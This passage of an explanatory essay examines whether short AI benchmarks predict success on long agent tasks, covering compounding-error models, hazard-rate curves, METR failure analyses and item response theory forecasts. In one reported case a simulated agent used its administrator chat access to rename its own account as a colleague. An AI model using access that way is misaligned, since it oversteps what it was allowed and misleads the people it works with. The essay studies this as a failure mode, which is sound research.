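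**Repairing mistakes has the opposite effect.** If a system notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step does lasting damage is

(1 − p) × (1 − r)

If a system gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The task length at which it has an even chance of success rises from 69 steps without repairs to 693 with them, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

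The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where one slide called ordinary language models "doomed". That prediction was wrong, since models can now finish a work week's worth of programming. They must have become much more accurate per step or good at repairing mistakes, and probably both.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

The steps in a real task are hard to count, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a person would need instead. Ord proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life. A system with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day has a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days.

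If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

The people METR hired did not fit the pattern as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would have given them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also pointed out that a mixture of more and less able people would produce the same curve.

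In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the rate to change:

chance of success = e^(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, s sets the overall scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

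The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. With a constant rate, the 99% horizon is about a 69th of the 50% horizon. With a k of 0.6, it is less than a thousandth. For a model with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes under the first assumption and two minutes under the second, which is not much longer than a person takes to answer a SQuAD question. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because curves that fit the available data about equally well give very different values for them.

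A failure rate that falls as tasks get longer also doesn't prove that systems become less likely to fail as they work. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of failing in each minute of a hard task and a 1% chance in each minute of an easy one. If half the tasks of every length are hard, it would succeed at 94.5% of one-minute tasks. If the average failure rate of 5.5% applied to every minute of every task, the model would succeed at 18% of 30-minute tasks. It would actually succeed at 39%, and nearly all of those would be easy tasks. The failure rate would appear to fall with task length, although it stays constant within each task.

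Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but that repeated attempts at the same task can help. If the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task should be as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task, because in both cases the system has to get through 60 minutes of risk.

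For the five leading models in an earlier release of METR's data, succeeding twice was more likely than that. Under Zhao's assumptions, this is evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. Either the risk of failure rises during a task, or human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI. In METR's later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

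Zhao also cites the finding that, in the same data, a model's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. If models failed mainly through random mistakes, their results on the same task would be mixed more often. This suggests that failure depends more on whether the model can do that particular task than on how many chances it has to make a mistake. The compounding formula is therefore a weak guide to real work, even if p is measured perfectly.

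### What goes wrong in long tasks

Some failures on long tasks have no counterpart in short items. In one case, an AI agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

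Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* to show how ordinary steps can combine into a failure. The agent had to do several things that SQuAD's questions and GLUE's sentence pairs did not require: plan, use the chat program, seek information it did not have, keep track of whom it had asked, and recover when no answer came.

To see why models failed at METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before answering.

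| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The change in the first row is large. GPT-4 often kept repeating the same actions, while o1 usually tried something else. The increase in giving up is harder to interpret because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Only 13 of the 63 failures, those due to faulty reasoning or arithmetic, are of a kind that a test with one answer per item could easily reveal.

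Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. Claude, an AI model, read each run's record and filled in a form about it. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

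Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover, but it does show that the information needed for a repair was usually available. A person whose search turns up a page contradicting an earlier assumption can go back and revise that assumption. A SQuAD question has no earlier assumption to revise, so a system could answer them all correctly without ever having done this.

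Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the plan or policy itself was flawed, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

### The case for short tests

Short tests may still predict success on long tasks. A test can predict an ability it doesn't require, as long as systems that do well on the test also tend to have that ability. Short tests are also cheap and quick to repeat, so a single model can take dozens of them.

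Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used the scores of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, to forecast those of later models. OpenAI had tested eight versions of different sizes on a large collection of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks dated from the 2010s, including LAMBADA, HellaSwag and the SuperGLUE tasks. Finnveden sorted them into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and the best possible result as 1. Finnveden then plotted the scores against how well each version predicted the next word in ordinary text.

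Most categories, from translation to working out what pronouns refer to, improved at similar rates. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and Adversarial NLI, whose items people had written to fool earlier models. Finnveden extended the curves and estimated that getting close to the best possible scores would take at least 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, and probably 100,000 to a million times as much if developers simply made the same kind of model larger.

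The curves predicted the average scores of later models well. Google's PaLM used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) added its results to the graph, and the average fell almost exactly on the trend. SuperGLUE was above it, while the Winograd and text-completion tasks were below. Finnveden warned that the average gave equal weight to very different tests, and that newer methods should have put PaLM above the trend. A year later GPT-4 was also on trend on average, but OpenAI had published comparable scores for only four of the benchmarks.

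So far, this shows that short tests can predict later results on short tests. Finnveden also thought that a model with near-perfect scores could easily be adapted to handle customer service, routine correspondence and research assistance. But he thought no score on these benchmarks would give much direct evidence that a model could form longer-term plans.

In 2024, other researchers predicted results on agent tasks, in which a model acts over several steps. They found that a few underlying numbers for each model could account for most of its scores on standard tests. Using these numbers and the results of weaker models, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. Their tests included two from 2019, HellaSwag and WinoGrande (a larger set of Winograd-style sentences), and newer tests of mathematics and programming. The programming tests were particularly important for the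 prediction.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of short tests, because results on items with one answer predicted results on tasks with many steps. But the agent tasks were still short compared with a day's work, and the prediction succeeded partly because the short tests included one of the skill that the agent tasks needed most.

Combining many tests also makes prediction easier. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* used models' training compute to forecast their scores. It predicted averages over many tasks moderately well and scores on individual tasks less well, though still better than chance. This suggests that a broad average of short items is a better basis for forecasting long-task performance than a score on SQuAD or Winograd sentences alone.

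Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, worked in the other direction and used models' results to estimate how long tasks take people. Their method, item response theory, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. It also gives each task a number a, which measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

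A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Liu and colleagues estimated abilities and difficulties without using human times, then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with the times people had taken. Difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human time.

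This line gave estimates of how long people would take on tasks that nobody had timed, including real programming problems, machine learning competitions and professional assignments from 44 occupations. By these estimates, the length of task that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months.

The result supports the idea that one general ability explains much of a model's success across tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues had similarly found that models tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between two models' task-by-task results.

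BRIDGE is weaker evidence about the benchmarks of the 2010s because it used none of them. Its short items were METR's own software questions. Its data also included many long tasks, so it did not have to predict success on tasks lasting hours from items lasting seconds.

### Correlation across models

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. A researcher who knew only the children's shoe sizes could make a decent guess about which of them read best. But buying a child larger shoes would not improve the child's reading, and nobody would use shoe size to decide whether a particular child could manage a particular book.

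Language models have improved at short items and long tasks together, probably because developers have used more computation, more data and better training methods for each generation. As long as both keep improving together, scores on one will help predict scores on the other. The prediction can fail if a developer improves a model's performance on only one of them.

Fine-tuning in the 2010s could raise a system's scores on short items without making it useful for longer work. The fine-tuned systems that outscored ChatGPT on SuperGLUE tasks could not write a computer program, so ranking them and ChatGPT by those scores would have reversed their order of usefulness for longer work.

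Finnveden had anticipated this problem. A system fine-tuned to match people on one dataset might have learned accidental patterns in it, so its success would not have been very impressive. It would have been much more impressive for a single model to match people on nearly all the benchmarks after at most 100 examples of each. The studies that found useful correlations looked mainly at general-purpose models like this.

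Developers can also enable a model to complete longer tasks without changing its knowledge. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Access to a calculator would have changed the result again. A forecaster could not have predicted either improvement from the original model's score on single items without also knowing how people would use the model.

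Nothing substitutes well for testing a particular system on long tasks before making a decision about it. Such tests have large errors, as METR's interval of five to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. But they include the planning, searching and recovering from mistakes that the work requires, whereas a prediction from short items depends on the new system resembling the old ones.

### What happens when everyone scores 98%

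A correlation becomes harder to see when all the scores are close together. Chance errors in the test scores shrink it approximately as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(V ÷ (V + E²))

Chance error in test scores lowers their observed correlation with success on long tasks, especially when the models' true scores are close together. Suppose the true correlation for a 250-item test is 0.9. While models average 80% and their true scores typically differ from that average by 10 points, the typical chance error in one score is about 2.5 points, and the observed correlation is 0.87. Once they average 98% and typically differ by half a point, the chance error is 0.9 points, and the observed correlation falls to 0.44. Label noise can reduce it further, because models may gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to ability.

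The method used in BRIDGE has the same limit. If every model answers an item correctly, the results show that the item is easy for even the weakest model, but not how easy. Liu and colleagues left out cybersecurity tasks that no model had solved for a similar reason: the results couldn't show how far those tasks were beyond the strongest model. A benchmark on which every model gets nearly everything right adds little to an estimate of ability, however many items it has.

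In the 2022 update, Finnveden expected newer and harder benchmarks to be more informative, because people can learn only so much from tests that models have almost solved. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag in March 2023, when its time horizon on METR's software tasks was four minutes. By the autumn of 2026, the best models had a horizon of about a work week, some 600 times as long, but their HellaSwag scores could be at most 4.7 points higher than GPT-4's.
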